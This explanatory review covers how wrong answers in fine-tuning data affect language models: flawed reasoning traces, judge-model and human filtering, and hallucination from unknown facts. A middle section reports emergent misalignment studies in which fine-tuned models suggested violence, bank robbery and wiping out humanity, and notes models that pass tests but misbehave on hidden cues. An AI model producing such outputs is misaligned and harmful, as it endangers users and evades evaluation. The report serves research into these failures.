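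Correctness mattered much more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Llama-3.1-8B solved 38% of the puzzles after training on traces with right answers and 21% after training on traces with wrong ones. The other two models showed similar gaps.

A wrong final answer doesn't mean every step was wrong. Chandra and colleagues read ten of the Gemma model's traces with wrong answers and ten with right answers. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of those with right answers were fundamentally flawed. One solution counted some combinations of school courses twice and still arrived at the correct total of nine.

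To find the limit, they mixed in traces that were flawed throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH was 23% with no flawed traces, 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% with half, 12% with three quarters and 8% when all were flawed. The untuned model scored 12% without worked examples, so training only on flawed traces was worse than not training at all.

A model may also learn to give correct answers from traces that make no sense. *Position* (2025) describes an experiment in which Llama and Qwen models trained on wrong steps followed by right answers outperformed models trained on correct steps. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), models trained from scratch on steps unrelated to the problem did about as well as those trained on correct steps, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that small models trained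 on traces swapped between unrelated problems solved 82% of problems of a familiar type without ever writing a valid trace. Such a model would badly mislead users who read its explanation to check an answer, even when the answer was right.

### Why procedures can tolerate errors that facts can't

A procedure appears in many training examples. In a set of 1,000 percentage problems, for instance, every solution might use the correct method while 50 contain arithmetic slips, each different. Most lines in those 50 solutions still follow the method, so training reinforces it far more than any single mistake. The method probably also appeared in the base model's pretraining data.

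A false fact can do more harm than a wrong result in a long worked solution. A fact may appear in only one example, so if the answer about Medicare is false, correct answers about Canadian visas don't fix it. Length also matters, because the model learns to predict each token of the answer. A wrong number at the end of a 200-word solution affects a few of those tokens, and the rest can still be sound. If the answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is "It is Sydney", the only word that matters is wrong.

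This explanation works only for errors that vary. If all 1,000 solutions misuse the same formula, the model learns the mistake as part of the procedure, much as choosing wrong options became a habit in Cho's experiment. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier work by Havrilla and Iyer, who found that models coped with many isolated miscalculations but were highly sensitive to errors that corrupted every later step. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found a similar problem when models answer questions. In the faulty solutions it analyzed, early errors usually carried through to the end.

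### Bad answers in one field, bad behaviour in others

Wrong answers in the training data can make a model harmful as well as less accurate. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security holes, which the answers did not mention. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

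In two control experiments recounted in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect. It seems to matter whether the answer looks like an attempt to harm the person asking.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that the effect extended well beyond code (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and write a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, tested them on 44 unrelated prompts, and counted the responses that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

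Every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. When asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, perhaps partly because models trained on the obvious ones gave more absurd replies, which the grader did not count.

### How much good data prevents it?

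Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code answers were insecure, or when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong. The latter figure is close to the error rate Hosen estimated for the study-abroad data, but the two kinds of error may not be comparable, because Wang's team asked for wrong answers, whereas Gemini was asked for good advice. Hosen also did not test for misalignment.

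Diluted bad data may still affect a model even when tests detect no misalignment. The OpenAI team found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, that was stronger in every misaligned model. It rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming, finance, health and law datasets in which between 10% and 90% of the answers were correct. In finance, health and law, competence rose sharply between 10% and 25% correct and then levelled off, while in programming it improved more gradually. Misalignment became noticeable only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong, and not at all for code. The paper's results section describes the effects of 10–25% wrong data as insignificant, but its conclusion describes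 a dramatic drop. The "100% correct" point in its charts is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning, so the experiment can't distinguish harm caused by a few wrong answers from harm caused by fine-tuning itself.

Further training on good data can also reduce the harm. Wang and colleagues gave the model trained on insecure code 35 small updates on secure code, and only 0.1% of its answers were then misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours were still slightly above their original levels after 180 updates.

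In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on how general this quick recovery is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and more risky advice did not make it misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a realigned model could become misaligned again. The experiment shows that an effect of answer length can be mistaken for a change in values, but it doesn't refute OpenAI's earlier result, because it used a different model and subject.

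### What causes it, and how common is it?

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to the kinds of speaker a base model learns to imitate from pretraining text, some of whom are malicious. On their account, training on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate a speaker who would give such advice, including that speaker's other habits. In support, they found that strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour, but different bad datasets activated different combinations of features, so a single character can't account for all the misalignment.

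A rival explanation, reflected in the subtitle of Giordani's paper, is that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety alignment. One OpenAI result counts against a simple version of this. A GPT-4o model that had never had safety training was not broadly misaligned at first, but the same fine-tuning made it about as misaligned as the ordinary model.

Susceptibility varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, hallucination and dangerous advice. They excluded test questions from the field of the training data. If a behaviour's rate was $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ after, they measured the change as a share of the possible increase:

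$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average across behaviours and datasets was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. These differences had no clear link to model size. Training on good answers to the same prompts produced a change close to zero, so most of the effect came from the bad answers.

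The extreme results may have other explanations. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, so some of its false answers may reflect lost competence. Because Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, the fine-tuning method, LoRA, left part of most of its layers untouched and may have had less effect on it. Each model was trained only once on each dataset.

The usual way of measuring the effect can miss it. Most researchers use a short list of questions from Betley and colleagues and report one percentage. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code scored an average of zero on eight of those questions, even though they gave discriminatory answers more often ($\Delta = 0.18$). They also cite Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that some attempted fixes produced models that passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues.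 A score of zero after a developer adds good data is therefore only weak evidence that the problem has gone.

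## Do human or model checks on answers produce a more reliable model?

Human curation and filtering by a judge model can both produce a model whose answers people prefer. There is much less evidence that either reduces false statements. In one experiment, filtering raised a general quality score, but the trained model hallucinated slightly more often. The most promising results on hallucination came from having a strong model write its own answer before judging the existing one.

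### Four kinds of quality control

People use "quality control" for four different practices, which catch different errors.

| Practice | What happens | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by people | A person composes the answer | Leftover placeholders, invented summaries of missing articles | The writer's own mistaken beliefs |
| Review by people | Someone else reads and corrects the answer | Irrelevant, incomplete or unsafe answers, and claims the reviewer knows to be false | Plausible claims outside the reviewer's knowledge |
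| Rating by a judge model | A model scores the answer | Blank, off-topic and obviously wrong answers | False claims that the judge would make itself |
| Checking by program or against sources | Software tests the answer, or someone looks the claim up | Wrong sums, code that fails its tests, claims that contradict the source | Anything the program can't test or the source doesn't cover |

The label "human-written" does not mean that anyone has checked whether an answer is true. Databricks staff wrote the answers in Dolly's training data, for example, but nobody systematically checked the facts.

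### One thousand chosen answers

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for human curation. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. They wrote 200 of the answers and took the rest from Stack Exchange (400), wikiHow (200), a Reddit forum for short fiction (150) and Super-NaturalInstructions (50).

LIMA took the top answer to a Stack Exchange question if users had given it a score of at least 10. Software then removed answers that were under 1,200 characters or over 4,096, used the first person or referred to other answers. The votes are some indirect evidence that an answer is correct, because many readers of those sites know the subject. The other rules concern style and length.

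Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. The researchers read 50 of LIMA's answers, judged half of them excellent and found that six failed to meet the request.

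These were impressive results for 1,000 examples in 2023, but none of the measures tests factual accuracy separately. In one of the paper's sample conversations, LIMA correctly mentions Neil Armstrong's first step on the Moon, then writes an essay in which Buzz Aldrin steps out before him. The user had asked for fiction but hadn't asked LIMA to change the order of events.

To test the effect of quality, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, one filtered for quality and one unfiltered. ChatGPT rated the answers of the model trained on filtered data half a point more helpful on a six-point scale. Because the filters removed short answers, ChatGPT's tendency to rate longer answers higher could account for part of the gain.

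### Does tuning teach only style?

Zhou and colleagues explained LIMA's success with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. As evidence, they reported that adding 30 conversations to the training set reduced failed replies from 15 out of 42 to 1 out of 46, although so few conversations could hardly have taught the model much about the world.

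If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, careful curation can improve how a model presents its knowledge but can't add knowledge it lacks. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), a later test, supports only part of this. It reports that 100 examples were enough to improve style and formatting on mathematics and on questions that require several facts, but the answers were still wrong. Reasoning kept improving as the training set grew, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning adds only style.

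In the same paper, reasoning errors correlated more closely with the total number of mistakes than formatting errors did. On mathematics, the squared correlations for Llama-3-8B were 0.98 for reasoning errors and 0.93 for formatting errors. This is weaker evidence, because reasoning errors are part of the total.

Style can also affect whether an answer is correct. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes adding only the stylistic part of alignment to a base model. Small changes, such as opening with "To find", led the model to work in steps, and it gave correct answers more consistently. Learning how to present an answer can therefore help a model use an ability it already has.

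The hypothesis is more plausible for facts than for reasoning. According to research reviewed in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning changes how confidently a model responds but not where it stores facts. In Cho's experiment, false labels seemed to suppress knowledge the model already had, so checking answers and removing false ones could still protect accuracy, even if true labels add little.

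### ChatGPT as the curator

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, replaced human curators with a judge model:

1. Software gives ChatGPT an Alpaca instruction, its input if there is one, and the answer.
2. ChatGPT rates the answer's accuracy from 0 to 5, then explains the rating.
3. The software keeps every example with a rating of at least 4.5. This left 9,229 of the 52,002.
4. The researchers fine-tune LLaMA on those examples with Alpaca's original settings.

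GPT-4 judged the resulting model, AlpaGasus, better than Alpaca on all four sets of test prompts. The researchers showed it each pair of answers in both orders, because order can affect a judge model's verdict. Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 prompts, and AlpaGasus won 63, lost 33 and tied 64, a margin too large to attribute to chance. The estimated computing cost of training the 7-billion-parameter model fell from $27.31 to $4.78.

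The benchmark results are less favourable. DROP, in the table below, tests reading comprehension that involves steps such as counting or arithmetic.

| Test | 7B, all data | 7B, filtered | 13B, all data | 13B, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 33.0 | 33.8 | 38.7 | 38.9 |
| DROP | 25.9 | 26.0 | 33.8 | 34.4 |
| HumanEval | 11.7 | 12.2 | 15.7 | 15.9 |
| MMLU | 40.9 | 38.8 | 47.9 | 46.1 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that filtering improved three of the four scores, but each gain was under one point, and on HumanEval that is less than one problem out of 164. The score on MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge, fell by about two points at both sizes. The smaller amount of data probably caused that drop, since models trained on a random sample of the same size scored lower still.

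The researchers didn't test truthfulness or hallucination. Their results show that filtering made answers more appealing to GPT-4 and to three people, but not that it made the answers more accurate.

### Was the "accuracy" rating about accuracy?

ChatGPT rated the examples in half-point steps. About 39,000 scored at least 4.0, so roughly 30,000 of the discarded examples scored exactly 4.0. The sample ratings that Chen and colleagues published suggest many of those answers were correct but brief.

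They also applied the filter to Dolly, where one answer defines a bicameral legislature as "a legislative body comprised of two separate chambers". ChatGPT described this as accurate but gave it 4.0 because it lacked further information or examples. Another answer correctly listed seven crops grown in California when the instruction was to name at least seven. ChatGPT also gave it 4.0, because California grows many others.

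By contrast, a long itinerary for New Delhi scored 4.5. It says that the Qutb Minar, at 240 feet, is considered the tallest minaret in the world, but the minaret of the Hassan II Mosque in Casablanca is nearly three times as high. ChatGPT described the itinerary as accurate and criticized only its lack of details such as opening times. A cut-off of 4.5 therefore keeps an answer with a false claim and discards two correct ones.

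ChatGPT could also misread an answer. One Alpaca answer about a banana reads "Animal: No, it's a vegetable". ChatGPT gave this answer a score of 2.0, with the incorrect explanation that it had classified the banana as an animal.

Chen and colleagues also tried rating answers for helpfulness instead of accuracy. A model trained on about 2,000 examples chosen this way beat one trained on the full dataset on three of the four sets of test prompts. This is more evidence that AlpaGasus's success on these tests may have had little to do with removing false answers.

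The filter kept about 20% of Dolly and 18% of Alpaca. It rejected many answers for being short, so these similar figures don't show that Databricks staff and text-davinci-003 made mistakes equally often. It also removed programming examples at an unusually high rate, including 88% of those that mentioned one of four common programming languages. AlpaGasus was no better than Alpaca at writing code, which the researchers attribute to this imbalance.

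### Does filtering reduce hallucination?

In *FiNE*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) ran the test missing from the AlpaGasus experiments. They trained Yi-1.5-9B on a Chinese version of GPT4-Alpaca and measured hallucination with HalluQA, a set of 450 questions designed to draw out false statements. They also measured the general quality of answers in Chinese with AlignBench, which uses a judge model to rate them.

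| Training data | AlignBench | HalluQA answers without hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| All 48,818 examples | 4.12 | 46.0% |
| AlpaGasus-style filter | 4.29 | 42.9% |
| FiNE's filter | 4.40 | 47.1% |
| FiNE's filter and better answers | 4.51 | 52.0% |
| Full FiNE method | 4.85 | 53.6% |

The AlpaGasus-style filter improved the quality rating but reduced the number of HalluQA answers without hallucinations by 14. A random selection of the same size scored 47.3%. The gap could be partly chance, so it is not firm proof that the filter causes hallucination, but it does show that higher ratings from a judge do not guarantee fewer false statements.

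FiNE's filter rates how reasonable and difficult each request is and how accurate its answer is. This is meant to correct a bias the researchers found in judge models, which tend to give low ratings to examples with complex requests. The filter keeps a reasonable, difficult request even if its answer is poor, because the next stage can replace the answer.

In that stage, GPT-4 receives only the instruction and writes its own answer step by step. It then compares this answer with the original, and the software keeps the one GPT-4 judges better. The AlpaGasus prompt asks for a score before any explanation, so the judge doesn't work through the problem first. He and colleagues found that judges used in this way misrated some answers.

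Replacing answers produced the largest gain on HalluQA, about five points. Choosing between the original and new answers gave 52.0%, compared with 50.4% when GPT-4's new answer was always used. The choice may therefore have helped, although the difference is only seven questions. A final stage added new examples for variety.

The full method raised the HalluQA scores of four base models by 6.0 to 7.6 points. Much of the gain came from questions meant to mislead. On questions that mainly test knowledge, three of the models improved by six to eight points, but GLM4-9B fell from 37.4% to 36.9%.

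GPT-4 wrote the replacement answers and also judged the trained models, which may have inflated the results. When it rated two answers as equal, the software kept the one with more lines, so the method also favours longer answers. More fundamentally, GPT-4 can't correct a mistake that it would make itself.

### Rewriting answers with a smaller model

Liu and colleagues trained a small model, CoachLM, to imitate human editors. From the 2,301 Alpaca examples that their language professionals had revised, they selected the 30% with the heaviest edits. They then fine-tuned ChatGLM2, which has six billion parameters, to turn each original into its revised version, and used the resulting model to rewrite almost all of Alpaca.

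The professionals' revisions mostly concerned matters other than truth.

| Main purpose of the revision | Share of revised answers |
|---|---|
| Add detail, explanation or reasoning | 43.7% |
| Rewrite for fluency, relevance or logic | 24.5% |
| Improve layout or tone | 23.3% |
| Correct facts, calculations or common-sense errors | 6.7% |
| Other, including safety | 1.9% |

The fourth row covers about 154 answers, or 3% of the roughly 4,900 examples reviewed. The true error rate was probably higher, because the table counts each revision only under its main purpose. Even so, CoachLM had few factual corrections to learn from and many examples of adding detail.

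CoachLM lengthened the average answer from 44 words to 143. The share of answers that ChatGPT rated at least 4.5 for accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.9%. On a sample of 150 answers, however, the average score from three human experts rose only from 71.2 to 75.0 out of 100. The two scales differ, but the large jump in ChatGPT's ratings probably reflects the extra detail more than the removal of errors.

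One evaluator also described a case in which CoachLM kept an invented claim and expanded on it. Rewriting carries this particular risk because a rewriter that misses a false answer can add plausible supporting detail to it, whereas a filter would leave the answer unchanged.

### Can software find the errors?

Another approach uses the model's own predictions during training to flag suspicious answers. Weber-Genzel and colleagues built the Donkii benchmark to test this approach. Their most successful method takes the probability that the model gives to each token of an answer and averages it over the whole answer and every pass through the data. Answers with lower averages are more suspicious.

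Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the method flags. Flagging more answers usually raises recall but lowers precision. Donkii summarises this trade-off as average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. The table gives the best result for each collection. P3 is another collection of research datasets converted into instructions.

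| Collection | Errors | Average precision by chance | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | Inserted by the researchers | 50.0% | 84.3% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Real | 34.9% | 48.1% |
| Alpaca | Real | 45.1% | 55.4% |

The method was much better at finding artificial errors than real ones. For factual and mathematical errors in Alpaca, it scored 55.7%, compared with 29.8% for chance, but the test contained only 14 such errors. For noise, such as leftover placeholders, it was barely better than chance. Simple rules can find many of these faults, so combining them with the method might work well.

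Precision would be lower in practice, because almost half of the Alpaca examples in the test contained errors, a much higher share than most developers would face. Suppose a method flags 60% of wrong answers and 40% of correct ones. If 46% of all answers are wrong, 56% of the flagged answers will be wrong. If 5% are wrong, only 7% of the flagged answers will be, and a reviewer would have to read about 14 of them to find each error.

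The method also misses wrong labels that match common misconceptions. If a model already gives "Sydney" a high probability as Australia's capital, that label will look correct. The tests used versions of T5 with at most three billion parameters. A stronger model might have fewer misconceptions, but on Alpaca the smallest version, with 60 million parameters, did best.

Correcting errors in the training data doesn't always improve the model much. Weber-Genzel and colleagues trained one T5 model on 117 tasks in which about 8% of the examples were wrong, and another on a corrected version. On new tasks, the first model had a ROUGE-L score of 35.7% and the second 35.9%. The first model also correctly answered some questions that were mislabeled in its training data. However, ROUGE-L could have missed some factual differences.

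Consistent errors were more harmful. One template in the P3 collection always had an empty label, and T0, a model trained on P3, always gave an empty response to that template. Software can find such errors more easily by combining the scores of all the examples in a task. On Super-NaturalInstructions, this raised average precision to 69.3%.

### How do people and models compare as checkers?

Zhou and colleagues measured how often people and GPT-4 agreed about which of two answers was better. A pair of raters scored one point for the same verdict, half a point if only one of them chose a tie, and nothing otherwise. Over 50 comparisons, pairs of people scored between 78% and 82%, while GPT-4 scored 78% with crowd workers and 79% with the researchers. Two raters choosing at random among the first answer, the second answer and a tie would score about 56%.

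GPT-4 agreed with human raters often enough to be a reasonable substitute for them in judging preferences. But agreement is poor evidence of accuracy, because two raters who don't know the facts can easily both prefer the more fluent answer. Experts also miss errors. Donkii's annotators sometimes overlooked crucial details and changed their verdicts after discussing an example.

The CoachLM experiments come closest to comparing human and model corrections directly. The team trained one LLaMA model on Alpaca with the professionals' revisions merged in, and another on CoachLM's version. A judge model compared each model's answers to 150 prompts with reference answers, most of which people had written from scratch. With ties counted as half a win, the original Alpaca model won 48.0% of comparisons, the model trained with human revisions won 52.0%, and the model trained on CoachLM's version won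 67.7%.

The comparison isn't equal, because people had revised only about 4% of the collection, while CoachLM had rewritten nearly all of it. From the trend in their results, the researchers estimated that about 7,300 human revisions would match CoachLM. That estimate is based on a judge's preferences, which don't directly measure reliability. A fair test of reliability would give people and a model the same answers to check, then count the false statements made by a model trained on each set of checked answers.

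The difference in speed is clearer. The professionals got through about 47 examples per person-day, while CoachLM revised 1.19 per second on a single processor, fast enough to cover all of Alpaca in about 12 hours. Huawei kept its human annotators when it added CoachLM to its data-cleaning system, and their output rose from about 80 to nearly 100 examples per person-day. The team attributes a 15–20% improvement to CoachLM after allowing for the annotators' growing experience.

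## Why can training on true answers make a model hallucinate?

Training on a true answer can make a model hallucinate if the base model knows nothing that supports that answer. As the model learns many such answers, it starts to give wrong answers to questions it answered correctly before fine-tuning. On subjects it knows nothing about, it tends to give the kind of answer it learned to give to unfamiliar questions in training. Developers can reduce both problems, but some remedies also remove correct information or stop the model from learning new facts.

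### Answering without knowing

Suppose a training example asks where Benedict is and gives the correct answer, "Hubbard County". If the base model has learned nothing about Benedict, it has no basis for choosing Hubbard County over any other place, but training still raises the probability of that answer. A common conjecture is that a model trained on many such examples learns to give specific answers whether or not it has the information to support them.

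*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found some early support for this. The researchers had Llama-2-7B write biographies and scored them with FActScore, which splits a text into short claims and reports the percentage that are correct. The base model scored 39.1 from memory and 55.4 with retrieved documents. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on the biographies written from memory and another on those written with documents. The copy trained on the more accurate biographies scored lower, at 35.7 against 37.9.

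A two-point gap on 183 test biographies could be partly chance. The effect was much larger with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The score fell to 23.5 when the preferred biographies came from the model with documents and the rejected ones from the model without them. It was 41.6 when both came from the model's own memory and FActScore was used to choose between them.

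### Sorting questions by what the model knows

A firmer test needs a way to tell which facts a model already has. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, on short factual questions built from Wikidata. They asked each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded one "greedy" answer, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to define four categories.

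| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All correct | Any result | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Some correct | Any result | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | None correct | Some correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
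| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

After fine-tuning, no version of the model in the category-by-category comparison answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly. This is good evidence that the "unknown" label was accurate, although failing 170 times doesn't prove that a model lacks a fact.

### Accuracy falls as unknown facts are learned

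Gekhman and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of unknown examples. Every label was the true answer. The test questions were about other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining. Because it had not been trained to say "I don't know", a drop in accuracy meant more false answers.

The model learned the known examples much faster than the unknown ones. Accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and then declined as the model learned the rest. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at the peak but prevented most of the later decline, so the unknown examples did little damage until the model had learned them.

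A linear equation fitted to all the runs describes the pattern:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

$N$ is the size of the whole training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. For a set that is half known and half unknown, the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5, or about 40.6%, once the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones. After it has learned the unknown half too, the prediction drops by 8.3 × 0.5 to 36.4%. Measured accuracy for such a set was 43.0% at its peak and 38.8% after 50 passes. Both predictions are more than two points too low, but the predicted fall of 4.15 points is very close to the measured fall of 4.2.

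The damage also reached seven kinds of question that were absent from the training data. The coefficients for these were smaller (3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for unknown ones) but had the same signs. Learning where unfamiliar places are could thus make a model worse at naming the founders of companies, as one would expect if it had learned a general habit of answering without grounds.

### Why stopping early helps

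Early stopping works because the model tends to learn the known examples before the unknown ones. A developer who ends training at the peak keeps the benefit of the known examples and avoids most of the harm from the unknown ones, but the model doesn't learn the new facts. A good stopping point is also harder to find for a large mixture, because different tasks may peak at different times. Ordinary instruction tuning may end before the worst of the damage, since it usually involves far fewer than 50 passes through the data. Wang and colleagues, for example, went through each of their twelve collections only twice.

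Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the facts a model knows best make the safest training data. They trained on one category of facts at a time, with the same number of examples in each.

| Training examples | All test questions, early stopping | Maybe-known questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 60.1 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
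| Maybe known | 43.6 | 69.9 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 59.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 52.9 | 25.8 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 67.6 | 41.8 | 95.5 |

Training on maybe-known facts gave the best results. Training on questions the model always answers correctly gives it no practice in recalling facts it retrieves only sometimes, and it has the most to gain from practicing those. This also suggests that fine-tuning teaches more than style, contrary to a strict reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, the model missed 44% of the questions in the category it had always answered correctly (last column).

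Training on maybe-known facts doesn't prevent all forgetting. *Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) trained Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B only on maybe-known facts. About half of those facts became highly known, but 21% of Qwen's highly known facts and 14% of Llama's dropped to a lower category. Some of these changes are noise, because random sampling can place a fact in a different category even without training.

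### What a model says when it has no idea

Those experiments mostly concern facts that a model already had. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied questions that lie outside its knowledge. Their explanation starts from the loss. On a familiar example, the model can lower the loss by using what it knows. On an unfamiliar one it can't, but it can still learn which labels unfamiliar questions tend to have. The best it can do is a single "blind guess" for all of them:

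$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

$P$ is a distribution over answers that ignores the question, and $s_i$ is the label of example $i$. With the usual loss, the best $P$ matches the mix of labels in the unfamiliar examples. If half of those labels are B and half are C, a model that gives each of the four options a probability of 0.25 has an average loss of 1.39. Splitting the probability evenly between B and C lowers the loss to 0.69 and requires no knowledge of the subject.

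Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MMLU questions with labels arranged in this way. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. When the labels for unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over all four letters, the predictions moved towards that distribution.

They then used TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, to test whether a model could learn a more useful default. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more false answers as questions became less familiar. A second model was trained on data that replaced the labels of unfamiliar examples with "I don't know", and it gave that answer more often as questions became less familiar. A third was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels assigned to questions at random, and it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar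 questions. This control shows that the labels have to match what the model doesn't know, because seeing the phrase often isn't enough to make a model more honest.

### Forgetting facts it used to know

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning, so hallucination by their definition is a form of forgetting.

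Qwen2.5-1.5B was fine-tuned on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested on other highly known facts. Its accuracy peaked at 93% in the first one or two passes through the training data, while it learned the question format. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. Without the unknown facts, accuracy did not fall this way. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same trends.

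The researchers tried restricting which parameters could change. Attention layers carry information between positions in the text, while feed-forward layers process each position separately and appear to store many facts.

| Training | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Known and unknown, all parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and unknown, feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
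| Known and unknown, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Training only the attention layers protected the old facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones. This method is useful for teaching a format or a style of answering, but not for updating the model's knowledge.

Self-distillation allows both. The model first trains for one pass on the known facts, and the developer saves a frozen copy. Training then continues on the full set with an extra term in the loss:

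$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{distill}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, and $L_{\text{distill}}$ grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy. With $\lambda = 1$, accuracy on the old facts fell only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before, with a gap of under 1.5 points. Methods that instead limit changes to the parameters, including LoRA and a penalty on parameter movement, left final accuracy on old facts between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

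### Habit, capacity or interference?

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for the forgetting. The model may learn to answer whether or not it has learned the relevant facts, as in the original conjecture. It may have too little capacity for both old and new facts, so that new ones replace old ones. Or new facts may interfere with old facts that have similar internal representations.

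To separate these, they taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The number of facts ranged from 1,000 to a million, and the model learned all of them in every case.

Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but by no more than 4 points with random identifiers, even with a million of them. If the cause were a general habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of name should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts, because the model had no prior knowledge of either. A simple lack of capacity to store facts would also have made a million random identifiers harmful.

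The team then created two intermediate types by replacing parts of the name-like labels with random characters. The similarity figures compare the model's internal representations, before fine-tuning, of the new names and of real cities. The falls are for 10,000 new facts.

| New names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
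| Name-like, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

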